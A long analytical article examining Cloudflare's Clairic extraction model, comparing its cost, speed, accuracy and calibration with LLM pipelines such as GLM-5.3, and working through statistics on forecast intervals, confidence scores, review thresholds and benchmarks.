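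Part of the gap may come from Cloudflare's discount on input that GLM-5.3 has recently processed, which costs only $0.26 per million tokens. The GLM-5.3 pipeline processes the same claim several times, so it may have received the discount. If it did, more of the money went on output, and the estimated speed rises to about 33 tokens per second. The rest of the gap could be waiting time, since Workers AI can queue requests when it has no free capacity. If so, some of the 38 seconds reflects how busy the service was that day, and a company repeating the test at a quieter hour might find a smaller difference. Waiting doesn't affect the cost comparison, because Cloudflare charges by the token.

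### The effect of the new price

Cloudflare calculated the 49% at the preview price. At the December price of $0.24, a claim of 1,000 tokens costs $0.14 more per thousand claims, or $140 more per million:

6,032 + 140 = 6,172, and (11,740 − 6,172) / 11,740 = 47%

A longer claim would reduce the saving further, but the claim can only have been so long. If GLM-5.3 read the whole claim three times at the full price, a claim of about 2,800 tokens would use up the $11,740 on input alone. Even at that length, the new price adds only $390 and the saving is still 45%, so the price increase makes little difference in this workflow.

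The cost increase matters more when there is no reply. Extraction and choice would cost $480 for a million claims of 1,000 tokens, which is 41% more than the October cost of $340 but still 92% less than the cost with GLM-5.3.

### The accuracy of the answers

According to Pogorelec, both pipelines got the facts and the decision right in every run that Cloudflare reported.

Three runs are weak evidence. A pipeline that is right only 80% of the time has a 51% chance of getting all three right (0.8³). Repeating one claim also can't show how a model handles different claims. A customer may describe two products in one message, forget to say when the damage happened, or ask for a refund in the first paragraph and a repair in the last. To show with reasonable confidence that a pipeline makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of claims, a company would need to run about 300 different claims without an error.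 A pipeline with a 1% error rate would pass that test only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

Clairic's estimate of the repair cost stayed the same between runs, while GLM-5.3 gave $250, $250 and $220. Clairic's consistency is unsurprising because the preview calculated its estimate in a single pass with no random choice, so the same input should give the same result. LLMs usually pick each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often, so their answers can change between runs. Developers can reduce this variation by making the LLM always pick the most likely token, although a service may restrict that setting for reasoning models.

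A consistent estimate is useful even if it is only roughly right. Suppose a company repairs products when the estimate is below $240 and otherwise refunds the customer. With GLM-5.3's estimates, two of three customers with identical claims would get a refund and the third would get a repair. With Clairic's, all three would get the same treatment.

A steady estimate isn't necessarily accurate, since a model that always answered $400 would be perfectly steady. Pogorelec's article mentions no repair bill or quote from a repair shop, so it's unclear whether $250, $220 or Clairic's figure was closest. If Clairic consistently overestimates by $50, averaging over many similar claims won't reduce that error, whereas GLM-5.3's random errors would partly cancel out. A company with old repair bills can check which model is more accurate by giving both the original claims and comparing their estimates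 with what it paid.

Cloudflare also ran Gemma 4 and Qwen as all-LLM pipelines, and neither could derive the repair cost. They may have given a wrong amount or declined to give one. Declining would be less of a failure. 杨 writes that Clairic's estimates depend on evidence in the source text, so the claim presumably contained some clue, such as a description of the damaged part. If the clue was weak, declining was cautious, and some companies would prefer that to a guess. A prompt that explicitly asked for a rough figure might have got one.

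### The choice of GLM-5.3 as the baseline

The size of the savings depends mainly on what Cloudflare compared Clairic with. GLM-5.3 is a demanding model for reading one claim, which is a single-turn task. Cloudflare describes the model as a coding model built for long projects with tools instead of single-turn chat. Because GLM-5.3 always reasons before it answers, it may have reasoned about the same claim three times, once for each step. Asking for the facts, the choice and the reply in a single request would have cut the reading and probably much of the reasoning.

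The failure of Gemma 4 and Qwen is the best argument for comparing Clairic with GLM-5.3 anyway, because a cheap pipeline that leaves out a value the company needs isn't a real alternative. Releasebot's *Cloudflare AI Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a November notice in which Cloudflare recommends GLM-5.3 for demanding work and Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.8 27B for smaller jobs. If these are the versions in the claim test, Cloudflare tried the small models it recommends and then compared Clairic with a larger one that could do the whole job. The comparison is realistic for the many companies that send simple extraction work to a large reasoning model.

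The only failure reported for the small models is in estimating the repair cost, which weakens the argument. Many support teams get that estimate from a price list or a technician, so they don't need an LLM for it. If the pipeline doesn't have to estimate the repair cost, an all-Gemma version becomes a serious competitor. Even if it read the claim three times and wrote as many tokens as GLM-5.3, about 1,700 per claim, it would cost roughly $810 per million claims. The cascade with GLM-5.3 writing the reply costs more than seven times as much. With Gemma writing the reply, the cascade would cost about $730 at the preview price and $870 at the new one, both close to the cost of the all-Gemma pipeline.

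A fairer test would have the same model write the reply in both pipelines, or leave the reply out. It would then compare Clairic and Clef with a fast LLM that extracts the facts and makes the choice in one request, with reasoning off and constrained decoding on. Gemma would be suitable. Inkling 2 Small would also be suitable, because developers can turn off its reasoning too, according to Releasebot. Cloudflare added that model, made by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, on 12 November.

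If the fast LLM writes 52 tokens per second, the speed estimated for GLM-5.3's reply, and needs 70 tokens for the facts and the choice, it would take roughly 1.3 seconds, plus a little time to read the claim. Clairic and Clef take 0.68 seconds, so they would be about twice as fast instead of 56 times. With a 200-token reply in both pipelines, the cascade would take roughly 4.5 seconds instead of 5.2, a saving of about 13%.

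A small outside test suggests the same thing. Zyte, which sells tools for collecting data from websites, had GLM-5.3 Flash extract eight fields from a product page. It got all eight right in 7.2 seconds, for $0.000118. Qubrid says the model's reasoning can't be turned off either, so the 7.2 seconds probably include some reasoning. If the model could extract the facts and choose between refund and repair in the same time, and GLM-5.3 took 18.6 seconds to write the reply, the pipeline would take 25.8 seconds and the cascade would save 25%. The first two steps would cost $118 per million claims, compared with $340 using Clairic and Clef. These figures are only a rough indication, because Zyte tested a single page and a product page is tidier than an angry customer's email. Cloudflare scheduled GLM-5.3 Flash for removal from Workers AI on 20 November, so a company that wants to use it now has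 to find another provider.

The differences in time and cost between the cascade and a fast LLM may be small enough for accuracy to decide the choice. Accuracy is worth far more money than the computing in any case. By Cloudflare's cost figures, the cascade saves $5,708 per million claims, or a little over half a cent per claim. Wrongly paying for one extra $250 repair in every 44,000 claims would wipe out that saving, while preventing such mistakes at the same rate would double it.

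## The airport forecast test and what the probabilities mean

A company using Clairic needs to know which answers it can trust, so Clairic attaches a probability or a range to its answers. These are useful only if they match how often the answers turn out to be right, which statisticians call calibration. Cloudflare's best evidence is a forecast of passenger numbers at US airports that was almost perfectly calibrated over 21 days. That is encouraging, but 21 days are too few to rule out ranges that are far too narrow, and the test did not cover the confidence scores on extracted values.

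### Calibration and the 80% interval

Suppose a model extracts 100 order numbers and gives each a confidence score of 0.9. The scores are calibrated if 90 of the numbers are right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident, and a company that planned for 10 errors gets 30. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but too inaccurate to use for paying invoices.

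Estimates need a range because they are almost never exactly right. Suppose the model estimates a repair at $250, with an 80% interval of $180 to $360. Such an interval usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so over many estimates, one bill in ten should fall below its interval and one in ten above. If the intervals contain every bill, they are too wide, and the company sets aside more money than it needs.

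Steyer writes that the median, interval and percentiles of a Clairic estimate all lie within a range the developer declares. The range should be generous, because if it ends at $1,000, the model presumably can't give any probability to a repair that costs $1,200.

A forecast field returns one estimate for each future step of a series, so a shop that asks for a week of daily sales gets seven. Each estimate has its own 80% interval, but the chance that sales fall within the interval on all seven days is much lower than 80%. If the days were independent, it would be 21% (0.8⁷).

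### How a model can learn percentiles

Training needs a penalty, or loss, that is lowest when the model outputs the right percentile. The usual choice is the quantile loss, also called pinball loss. For percentile τ (0.9 for the 90th), prediction *q* and actual value *y*, it is

loss = τ × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is at least *q*

loss = (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*

If the model gives 2.6 million passengers as the 90th percentile for tomorrow and 2.7 million turn up, the loss is 0.9 × 100,000 = 90,000. If 2.5 million turn up, the loss is 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000. The loss for guessing too low is nine times the loss for guessing too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up.

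With τ = 0.9, training settles on a prediction that the actual count exceeds on one day in ten. At that point, raising the prediction by one passenger lowers the loss by 0.9 on that day and raises it by 0.1 on each of the other nine, so the total doesn't change. If the count exceeded the prediction on two days, the same change would lower the loss by 1.8 and raise it by 0.8, so training would raise the prediction. Repeating this for 99 values of τ gives all the percentiles.

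Cloudflare may have trained Clairic this way, but neither Pogorelec nor 杨 reports that the company has confirmed it. The declared range would also fit another common method, in which the model divides the range into small bins, gives each a probability, and adds up those probabilities to find the percentiles.

### The 21 days

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) publishes how many people pass through its airport checkpoints each day. Cloudflare had the October preview of Clairic forecast the next day's count, 21 days in a row. Pogorelec reports that the forecasts missed by 3.3% on average and that 17 of the 21 actual counts fell inside the 80% interval. According to the travel site Johnny Jet, the TSA screened 16.44 million people in the first week of September 2026, or about 2.35 million a day. At that volume, a 3.3% miss is about 78,000 people.

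Three of the four counts outside the interval came on the weekend of Columbus Day, a public holiday on the second Monday of October. Nothing in the traffic history showed that a holiday was coming. Clairic also accepts text, so a developer could add a line such as "Monday is a public holiday" and compare the forecasts with and without it. If the line improves the forecast, Clairic would have an advantage over forecasting software that accepts only numbers.

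A live forecast may be harder than the test. The TSA updates its counts only from Monday to Friday, and updates are sometimes delayed in holiday weeks. Someone forecasting Sunday's traffic on Saturday has no count newer than Thursday's. If Cloudflare ran the 21 forecasts afterwards on the complete table, the model had more recent data than a user would have had at the time.

### How much 17 out of 21 can prove

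A calibrated 80% interval should contain 16.8 of 21 counts on average, and 17 is the closest whole number. But a poorly calibrated model whose 80% intervals contain only 70% of counts would still get 17 or more out of 21 about one time in five.

The true coverage is the share of days on which the actual value would fall within the interval in the long run. Its exact 95% confidence range is 58% to 95%. At 58%, the value would fall outside the interval on about two days in five, twice as often as it should. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points on either side would take roughly 250 days.

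These figures assume that the days were independent, which they weren't. Three misses fell on one weekend and probably had the same cause, so the 21 days contain less information than 21 separate tests would, and the true uncertainty is even larger than these figures show.

The clustering could also mean that the interval is too wide on ordinary days and too narrow on holidays, and that the two errors happened to average out near 80%. Without the three holiday misses, the interval contained 17 of 18 counts, or 94%. An airport planning its staff would want the opposite, since bad forecasts do the most harm on holidays. These counts aren't enough to tell, partly because dropping days for being misses inflates the hit rate. Even a calibrated 80% interval would contain at least 17 of 18 counts about 10% of the time.

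Coverage also has to be judged together with interval width, because an interval from zero to ten million passengers would contain every count. Pogorelec's article doesn't give the widths. If the errors follow a bell curve with an average miss of 3.3%, a calibrated interval would extend about 5% on either side of the forecast.

### Last week's count as a forecast

Airport traffic is fairly regular, so forecasting it with an average error of only 3.3% may not take much skill. Pogorelec doesn't mention comparing Clairic with a very simple forecasting rule, which would be the obvious check.

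Yesterday's count would be a poor baseline because traffic depends on the day of the week. The regional motoring and travel club AAA Northeast found that an average of 2.73 million people passed through the checkpoints on Sundays in 2025, compared with 2.16 million on Tuesdays. Using the count from a week earlier avoids this problem. For example, the forecast for Thursday 8 May 2025 would be 2,743,730 passengers, the count from 1 May. The actual count was 2,730,340, so the forecast would have been 0.5% too high.

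TSA's *passenger throughput* table has enough daily counts for January to May 2025 to try the rule on three 21-day stretches. The last column of the table below adds a crude interval, last week's count plus or minus 5%.

| Dates in 2025 | Public holiday | Average miss | Counts inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 23 February | Presidents' Day | 7.0% | 9 of 21 |
| 24 March to 13 April | None | 3.3% | 17 of 21 |
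| 28 April to 18 May | None | 3.8% | 16 of 21 |

In the March and April weeks, this rule matches both of Clairic's results. Catching 17 counts there is unsurprising because 5% is the width that fits those weeks, but the same width also catches 16 of 21 counts in the later weeks. In quiet weeks, catching about 80% of the counts therefore doesn't require AI.

Clairic's test included a holiday, though, and in February the rule of using last week's count did badly, missing by 22% on the Tuesday after Presidents' Day. Clairic probably did better in its three weeks than the rule would have. The size of the advantage is hard to guess, because February traffic was also climbing out of its January low, so last week's count tended to be too low even before the holiday. A fair comparison would take a few minutes in a spreadsheet, but it needs the counts for the 21 days that Cloudflare used.

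### Narrow intervals on unfamiliar data

Cloudflare warns that the intervals can be too narrow on unfamiliar data, a common weakness of trained models. A model learns from its training examples how far off its estimates tend to be. If it estimates the repair cost of a kind of machine it has rarely seen, its errors grow, but it may still return an interval of the usual width.

A company with its own records can correct for this. Suppose it runs Clairic on 50 past repairs and only 30 of the bills fall inside their 80% intervals. It can stretch every interval around its median by the same factor, perhaps 1.5, so that 40 bills fall inside, and then apply that factor to future intervals. It should check the factor on some later repairs, because a factor based on only 50 cases could be off by chance.

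Cloudflare also says that Clairic can't replace a time-series model trained on the data in question. Such a model learns from years of counts how traffic changes with the weekday, the season and each holiday, including Columbus Day. An airline that forecasts traffic every day should have one. Clairic makes more sense for forecasts that nobody would build a model for, such as next week's orders for each of 5,000 slow-selling spare parts. The baseline is especially useful here, because if last week's figure predicts orders just as well, the company can use it for free.

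### Confidence scores on extracted values

The airport test checked intervals, so it can't show whether an order number with a confidence score of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. There is little other evidence on this. OpenRouter calls Clef's probabilities "calibrated", but its entry for Clairic mentions only a confidence score and a null probability, though the difference in wording may mean nothing.

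Neural networks don't become calibrated by themselves. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), a paper on recognising when two records describe the same thing, summarises the history. Simple networks in the early 2000s usually gave good probabilities for yes-or-no questions. By 2017, Guo and colleagues had found that the best networks of the time did not, and that calibration worsened as accuracy improved. The paper attributes this to training that rewards high confidence in the correct answer regardless of how uncertain the case is.

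A company can check the scores on old documents for which it knows the answers. The numbers in this example are invented. Clairic reads the totals from 1,000 old invoices, and the company sorts the answers by confidence score:

| Confidence score | Average score | Invoices | Correct totals | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 or higher | 0.99 | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| 0.85 to 0.96 | 0.92 | 250 | 215 | 86% |
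| Below 0.85 | 0.70 | 150 | 90 | 60% |

The top group is calibrated and the other two are overconfident. Researchers often summarize such a table with the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and share correct, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.03, or three percentage points.

Published errors for LLMs can be similar in size. *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a study of extraction for clinical risk scores, measured them for claims that a finding was present or absent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had an error of 0.014 when it reported its own confidence. Qwen3.5-9B, the LLM Clef-flash is built on, had an error of 0.048 when its token probabilities were used as the score. Cloudflare's training may make Clairic behave differently, and reading an invoice total is a different task from deciding whether a finding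 is present.

In the study, a correction fitted on 30% of the labelled cases also reduced both errors to 0.002 on the rest. This correction, isotonic calibration, replaces each score with the share of correct answers seen around that score, and never reverses the order of two scores. In the invoice example, 0.92 would become 0.86. A simpler method, temperature scaling, uses one number to make all the scores more or less extreme. It reduced Qwen's error only to 0.033, so a company with enough labelled documents should probably prefer isotonic calibration.

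Corrections like these can't help if the scores fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 90% of invoices and gives every answer 0.9 is calibrated, but nobody can use its scores to choose which invoices to check. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a paper on extracting fields from business documents, found this kind of weakness in LLMs that rate their own answers. Their scores had an AUC of 0.692, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The paper attributes this to the many errors whose causes the model can't observe, such as an unreadable scan or an ambiguous layout.

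Its remedy is to combine several signals, including image quality and whether two different extraction calls agree. Steyer added a similar check while building the flight-search program. Clairic tended to name a city even when the traveller hadn't mentioned one, and it copied the outbound flight's date to the return flight. He therefore had Clef judge separately whether the conversation stated each value, and the program ignored Clairic's answer for any value Clef judged to be missing.

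### Choosing which answers people should check

Once a company knows how often answers are right at each score, it can decide which answers to accept. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends calibrating the confidence of each claim in an LLM's response separately, then deciding whether to accept the response, reject it, look for more evidence or pass it to a person. Clairic scores each field separately, so a company can set one threshold for totals and another for order numbers.

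The right threshold depends on what a check and a mistake cost. To continue the invented example, suppose an employee needs $2 worth of time to check a total and always catches a mistake, while a wrong total that slips through costs $20 on average. If *p* is the probability that the total is right, a check pays off when

(1 − *p*) × 20 > 2, so when *p* is below 0.90

A company that took the scores at face value would accept the middle group, with its average of 0.92. Only 86% of those totals are right, so accepting one costs $2.80 on average and checking it costs $2. For the 1,000 invoices, the options work out as follows:

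| Invoices that people check | Cost of checking | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,020 | $2,020 |
| Scores below 0.85 | $300 | $820 | $1,120 |
| Scores below 0.96 | $800 | $120 | $920 |
| All | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

The best threshold of the four is 0.96. With it, the employee checks 400 invoices and six wrong totals get through. The company should then test the threshold on invoices it didn't use to choose it, since a threshold may look best on one sample partly by chance. It should use a separate sample for photographed receipts, because blurred digits cause mistakes that don't occur in typed text.

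Null answers need a separate check. *OpenRouter's Extractions API Returns Typed Fields With the Evidence Attached* (2026) quotes OpenRouter's description of a null as "an answer, not a low score", so a null can have high confidence and still be wrong. The company can group its old invoices by p_null and count how often the value was actually missing in each group.

After the system goes live, employees should still check a small random sample of the invoices it accepts, perhaps one in a hundred. Otherwise they see only the invoices with low scores, and if a new supplier's layout makes Clairic misread totals at a confidence of 0.98, the supplier will notice the errors before they do.

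## Benchmarks, latency and outside evidence

Cloudflare tested Clairic again for the November release and got much better results than with the preview. The larger model answered a typical text request in about a third of a second and got 335 of 336 new text fields right. Cloudflare compared Clairic only with other extraction models, so the tests don't show whether it beats an LLM. The closest outside evidence comes from tests of the decision models Jev and Clef, and of LLMs that extract data.

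### Response times

In November Cloudflare reported these median times, measured on a server that it hosted itself:

| | Clairic-flash | Clairic |
|---|---|---|
| New text fields | 155 ms | 358 ms |
| New image fields | 305 ms | 453 ms |

Clairic's text latencies are consistent with the slot method. Clef, which is the same size as the larger Clairic but writes no values, takes 152 ms for about 800 tokens. If Clairic's requests were about as long and ran on similar hardware, writing the values took the remaining 206 ms of Clairic's time, or about 14 runs at 15 ms each, which is plausible for order numbers, dates and totals.

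Images added 150 ms for Clairic-flash but only 95 ms for Clairic, although Clairic is the larger model and should need more time to read an image. The image requests may have required shorter values, which would save Clairic more time because it takes longer to write each token.

A developer who calls Clairic over the internet will wait longer than this. In Steyer's flight-search program, which displays response times, the October preview of Clairic took 610 ms to answer "Did I already book Paris?" and Clef took 614 ms. Clef should need about 150 ms to process such a short question, so the network and waiting for the service probably added roughly 460 ms. With the same delay, Clairic-flash would take about 0.6 seconds and Clairic about 0.8. This estimate relies on only one request from one place, but any developer can repeat the measurement in a few minutes.

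A fixed delay also narrows the relative gap with fast LLMs, because they have the same delay. Jevals compared Jev with six LLMs on short decisions and measured medians of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for the LLMs. The slowest LLM took about five times as long as Jev. Almeida's estimate that Jev was 40 to 200 times faster came from a comparison with frontier LLMs, for which he gave response times of 3 to 329 seconds. The cheapest of the six LLMs cost $0.023 per thousand decisions, while Jev cost at least $0.029. Clairic's speed advantage over the same LLMs would probably be somewhat larger, because an LLM takes longer to write JSON for an invoice than the name of a support team.

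### Accuracy in Cloudflare's own tests

Cloudflare put its accuracy results on Clairic's model card, the page that describes a published model. Local Model Watch reproduces them as counts of correct answers, which convert to these percentages:

| Test | Answers checked | Preview | Clairic | Clairic-flash | D1.2 with OCR | ScaleDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text fields | 336 | 87.8% | 99.7% | 97.6% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
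| Fields from mixed inputs | 226 | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.2% | 51.3% | 69.0% |
| Checks based on customers' requests | 1,263 | 81.8% | 100% | 100% | 77.0% | 51.7% |
| Synthetic receipts, as text and images | 576 | 64.1% | 100% | 100% | 68.9% | 48.6% |

D1.2 and ScaleDown are rival extraction models. OCR (optical character recognition) software turns a picture of text into characters, which D1.2 then reads.

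The two rows of perfect scores are the least informative. Clairic-flash made 21 mistakes on the 562 answers in the first two rows. At that rate it would have made about 69 in the last two, but it made none. Those tests weren't easy, since the preview did worse on them than on the others. Cloudflare probably used the customers' requests, and receipts like the synthetic ones, to find and fix the preview's faults, as developers often do. If so, the perfect scores show that the fixes worked, but not how often the model fails on documents that nobody at Cloudflare has seen. The comparison with the rivals is also unfair on these two tests, because nobody tuned D1.2 or ScaleDown to pass them.

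The new text fields are better evidence if "new" means that Cloudflare kept them out of training. One mistake in 336 answers is an error rate of 0.3%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be above 1.5%. The answers came from only 96 requests, and mistakes within a document often share a cause, such as a confusing layout.

Mixed inputs are probably closer to what an accounts department receives. If Clairic gets 97.8% of fields right and the errors are independent, about 65 in 1,000 three-field invoices would have at least one wrong value (1 − 0.978³). Clairic-flash answers a fifth of a second sooner, but about 160 in 1,000 would have an error, which is a lot to accept for that gain in speed.

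Cloudflare recommends treating the results as "directional guidance". They clearly favor D1.2 over at least the preview, since D1.2 did better on new text fields and on receipts. Anyone who tried Clairic in October and gave up on it has a good reason to try again.

ScaleDown's model also competes with Clairic on OpenRouter. *OpenRouter's Extractions API Returns Typed Fields With the Evidence Attached* lists three models available there in November: Clairic, ScaleDown Extract at $0.04 per million input tokens, and Inception's Mercury Decide at $0.02. Only Clairic supports every field type, and ScaleDown Extract returns no source positions for PDFs. OpenRouter's sample invoice cost $0.00011 on Clairic at the preview price, which works out to 1,100 tokens. At Clairic's December price, ScaleDown would save $220 on a million such invoices. If checking an invoice costs $2 in employee time, 110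 extra checks would cancel that saving. ScaleDown would have to be almost as accurate as Clairic to be worth choosing, and in Cloudflare's tests it was much less accurate.

The table has no column for an LLM, so a company that now uses Gemma or GLM-5.3 for its invoices can't tell from these results whether switching to Clairic would reduce its errors.

### The October tests and the current model

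The damaged-product claim and airport forecast tests both used the 9-billion-parameter preview. Cloudflare has since replaced it with a larger model that produces its values differently, so neither test measures the model now served as Clairic. They don't measure Clairic-flash either, which is the same size as the preview but a different model.

The time saving of 69% that Pogorelec reported should hold up anyway, because Clairic's own speed hardly affects it.

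The accuracy result was weak evidence from the start, and the November table weakens it further. The preview got every fact right in each run of one claim, but it got 12% of the new text fields wrong. At that rate, it would get all three facts right on only 68% of claims. Cloudflare may have picked an easy claim or been lucky.

The forecast result is the hardest to apply to the current model. Cloudflare trained new heads for predicted values, and those heads determine how wide the intervals are. The 17 hits in 21 days therefore came from a model that Workers AI no longer serves at that address. None of the four November tests is labelled as a forecasting test. Because the weights are public, an outsider could use the current model to forecast a few hundred days of airport traffic, which would be far more informative than the original 21.

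### Two Decision Indexes

Clef shares its base model with the larger Clairic, so tests of Clef give some idea of how reliable Cloudflare's own scores are. Two unrelated leaderboards are called "Decision Index", which makes the results harder to follow.

For the older claim, Cloudflare ran Clef on the Jev Decision Index on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and reported a higher score than Jev's. It also ran TypeSafe's own benchmarks and reported that Clef won in three of four areas, losing only on judging records of what AI agents had done. The Register, quoted by Slashdot, noted that nobody had yet reproduced the scores for the official ranking. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, private tests run by the index's maintainers made up 80% of the full score in mid-October. If the index worked the same way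 two weeks earlier, Cloudflare would have been able to run only the public 20%.

The other index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) released a second version on 8 November, with 45% of the score based on private data to make cheating harder. It combines six tests:

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | 30% | Make decisions about documents and extract facts from them |
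| AA-Symmetry | 15% | Stay consistent when someone reorders the options or negates the question |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 15% | Answer knowledge questions, or choose "I don't know" |
| HLE-MultiChoice | 15% | Answer very hard exam questions, or decline |
| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | 15% | Judge workplace documents |
| When2Call | 10% | Decide when to use a software tool |

Drex Max from Nace AI and GLiDE from Fastino Labs led the outside ranking of decision models with 73 points, followed by Baseten's Mammoth 27B with 72. Clef was not among these leaders, and it cost $859 per million tasks, compared with $102 for Drex Max. Cloudflare's October result may have been accurate and still be a poor guide to November, because decision models improve from month to month. A buyer who chose Clef because it beat Jev would now pay about eight times as much as for Drex Max.

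AA-Paperclip is the closest of the six to Clairic's work. Its 1,500 documents include receipts, invoices and résumés, and a model gets credit for a document only if all 15 answers are right. This rule is realistic for a company that enters whole invoices into its books, but it is strict. A model that got 97.8% of answers right, Clairic's score on mixed inputs, would get credit for about 72% of documents (0.978¹⁵, if errors are independent).

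### The case for and against benchmark scores

Almeida argues that accuracy is the wrong measure. He writes that a model that does a task correctly 95% of the time can't automate it unless its output indicates which results are wrong.

Suppose two models each read 1,000 invoice totals and get 950 right, so both score 95% on an accuracy benchmark. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. The second gives 100 answers a low score, and 45 of its 50 mistakes are among them. An employee who checks those 100 answers catches all but five of the second model's mistakes, but would have to check about 900 of the first model's answers to do as well.

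This is a good argument against ranking models by accuracy alone, but benchmarks can also measure reliability. Artificial Analysis now uses a Decision Score, which rates each answer from 0 to 100. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below. Within each half, the score depends on the model's confidence, so a confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one.

The exact scoring formula matters because a poorly chosen one rewards overconfidence. For example, a linear formula might start at 50 points, add 50 × confidence for a right answer, and subtract the same amount for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence would average 56 points, but it would average 60 if it always reported 100% confidence. To reward honest confidence reports, the formula must penalize overconfidence on wrong answers more than it rewards the same overconfidence on right ones.

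Benchmarks also have an advantage over a vendor's assurance of reliability, because every model gets the same questions and someone other than the vendor can score the answers. Testing on a company's own documents is better still, but few companies want to label a few hundred invoices to compare a dozen models. A benchmark can first narrow the list to two or three models.

### Jev's training and its stated probabilities

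TypeSafe trained Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards answers that earn more. Chat models usually earn rewards for replies people prefer or results a program can verify. Almeida writes that Jev's training aims instead at honest probabilities.

One reward that does this is a squared penalty. If the model gives probability *p* to its answer, it loses (1 − *p*)² when the answer is right and *p*² when it is wrong. For a kind of question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the average penalty is:

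- 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it says 0.7
- 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 if it says 1.0
- 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25 if it says 0.5

The calibrated answer has the lowest penalty, so training pushes the model towards it. TypeSafe's actual reward may differ. Any such training makes probabilities calibrated only on questions like those in the training data, and a customer's questions may be very different.

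*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) evaluated Jev on a public collection of messages to a bank, each belonging to one of 77 categories. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of 1.0, but only 44% of the time when it gave 0.6 to 0.7, so it was overconfident by about 20 percentage points in that range.

Whether this contradicts TypeSafe depends on what "calibrated" means. Almeida explains it as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", and Jev easily met that standard but missed the usual, stricter one. The weaker standard is enough to decide which messages an employee should look at first, but a threshold would still need testing.

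In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) reports seeing users keep the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. In the bank test, that threshold would have accepted every answer scored between 0.6 and 0.7, and more than half of those were wrong.

Islam cut the calibration error by a third by fitting a single temperature on 50 labelled messages. Temperature scaling did about as well for Qwen3.5-9B in the clinical study described earlier. Labelling 50 messages takes an employee perhaps an hour, and a company using Clairic could try the same with 50 old invoices.

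Ordinary LLMs can also give good probabilities. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) compares 21 systems on 534 decisions, with separate scores out of 100 for intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. These are the results for Jev and three LLMs, from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Model | Overall | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Price per 1,000 decisions |
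|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 75.4 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | $0.040 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2 | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | $0.242 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9 | 90 | 68 | 82 | 27 | $0.264 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.8 | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | $0.594 |

Jev ranked first of all 21 systems, but two of these LLMs scored higher on both intelligence and calibration. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores (the fourth root of their product), so a single low score reduces it heavily. DeepSeek's score of 17 for cost lowers its overall score to 57.8. DeepSeek would have 96, GPT-5.6 Luna 93 and Jev 86 if only intelligence and calibration counted.

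The right weighting depends on what a mistake costs. DeepSeek costs about 55 cents more than Jev per thousand decisions. If a wrong decision costs $20, DeepSeek pays for itself by preventing one mistake in 36,000 decisions. For sorting news stories, where a mistake costs almost nothing, Jev is the better buy. Payments are much more like the first case, so the savings of time and money that Cloudflare advertises are a weaker argument for using Clairic there.

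### Wrong values in valid JSON

The case for using Clairic instead of an LLM would be strongest if LLMs often returned well-formed but wrong values. Constrained decoding can't prevent these errors, so their rate depends on how well the LLM reads its input.

Flexprice's (2026) benchmark, FinePrint, measures how well LLMs extract billing terms from contracts. It uses signed contracts from public filings, including scanned pages and documents with visible corrections. Each LLM gets the text as numbered lines and has to fill in a fixed billing schema. Flexprice compares every field with a private, handwritten answer key. It reports that the best model misses a fifth of the terms that determine the bill, such as the fee, the billing cycle and the currency.

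An error rate of a fifth is high, but the LLM may not have caused all of the errors. Its input is text produced by OCR, which may already contain misread digits. Contracts are also harder than invoices. A fee may depend on a table in an appendix, with an exception in a later amendment, whereas an invoice usually prints its total next to the word "total". In Zyte's test of a product page, GLM-5.3 Flash got all eight fields right. A general error rate for LLMs is therefore not very useful, and a company has to measure the rate on its own kind of document.

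A high error rate for LLMs wouldn't prove that Clairic would do better. Clairic started out as an LLM, so it may well be confused by the same clauses. It may even do worse on these contracts, because it writes only the values, while an LLM that reasons before it answers can compare the appendix with the amendment in writing. Flexprice's benchmark would be a good test because its answers are private, so Cloudflare can't have trained on them.

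### Small models that only point

Some extraction models are far smaller than Clairic and do not generate text. GLiNER2.5, which Fastino Labs released in August, comes in versions with 74 million, 200 million and 300 million parameters. The smallest has less than 1/300 of Clairic's parameters and should run on an ordinary laptop.

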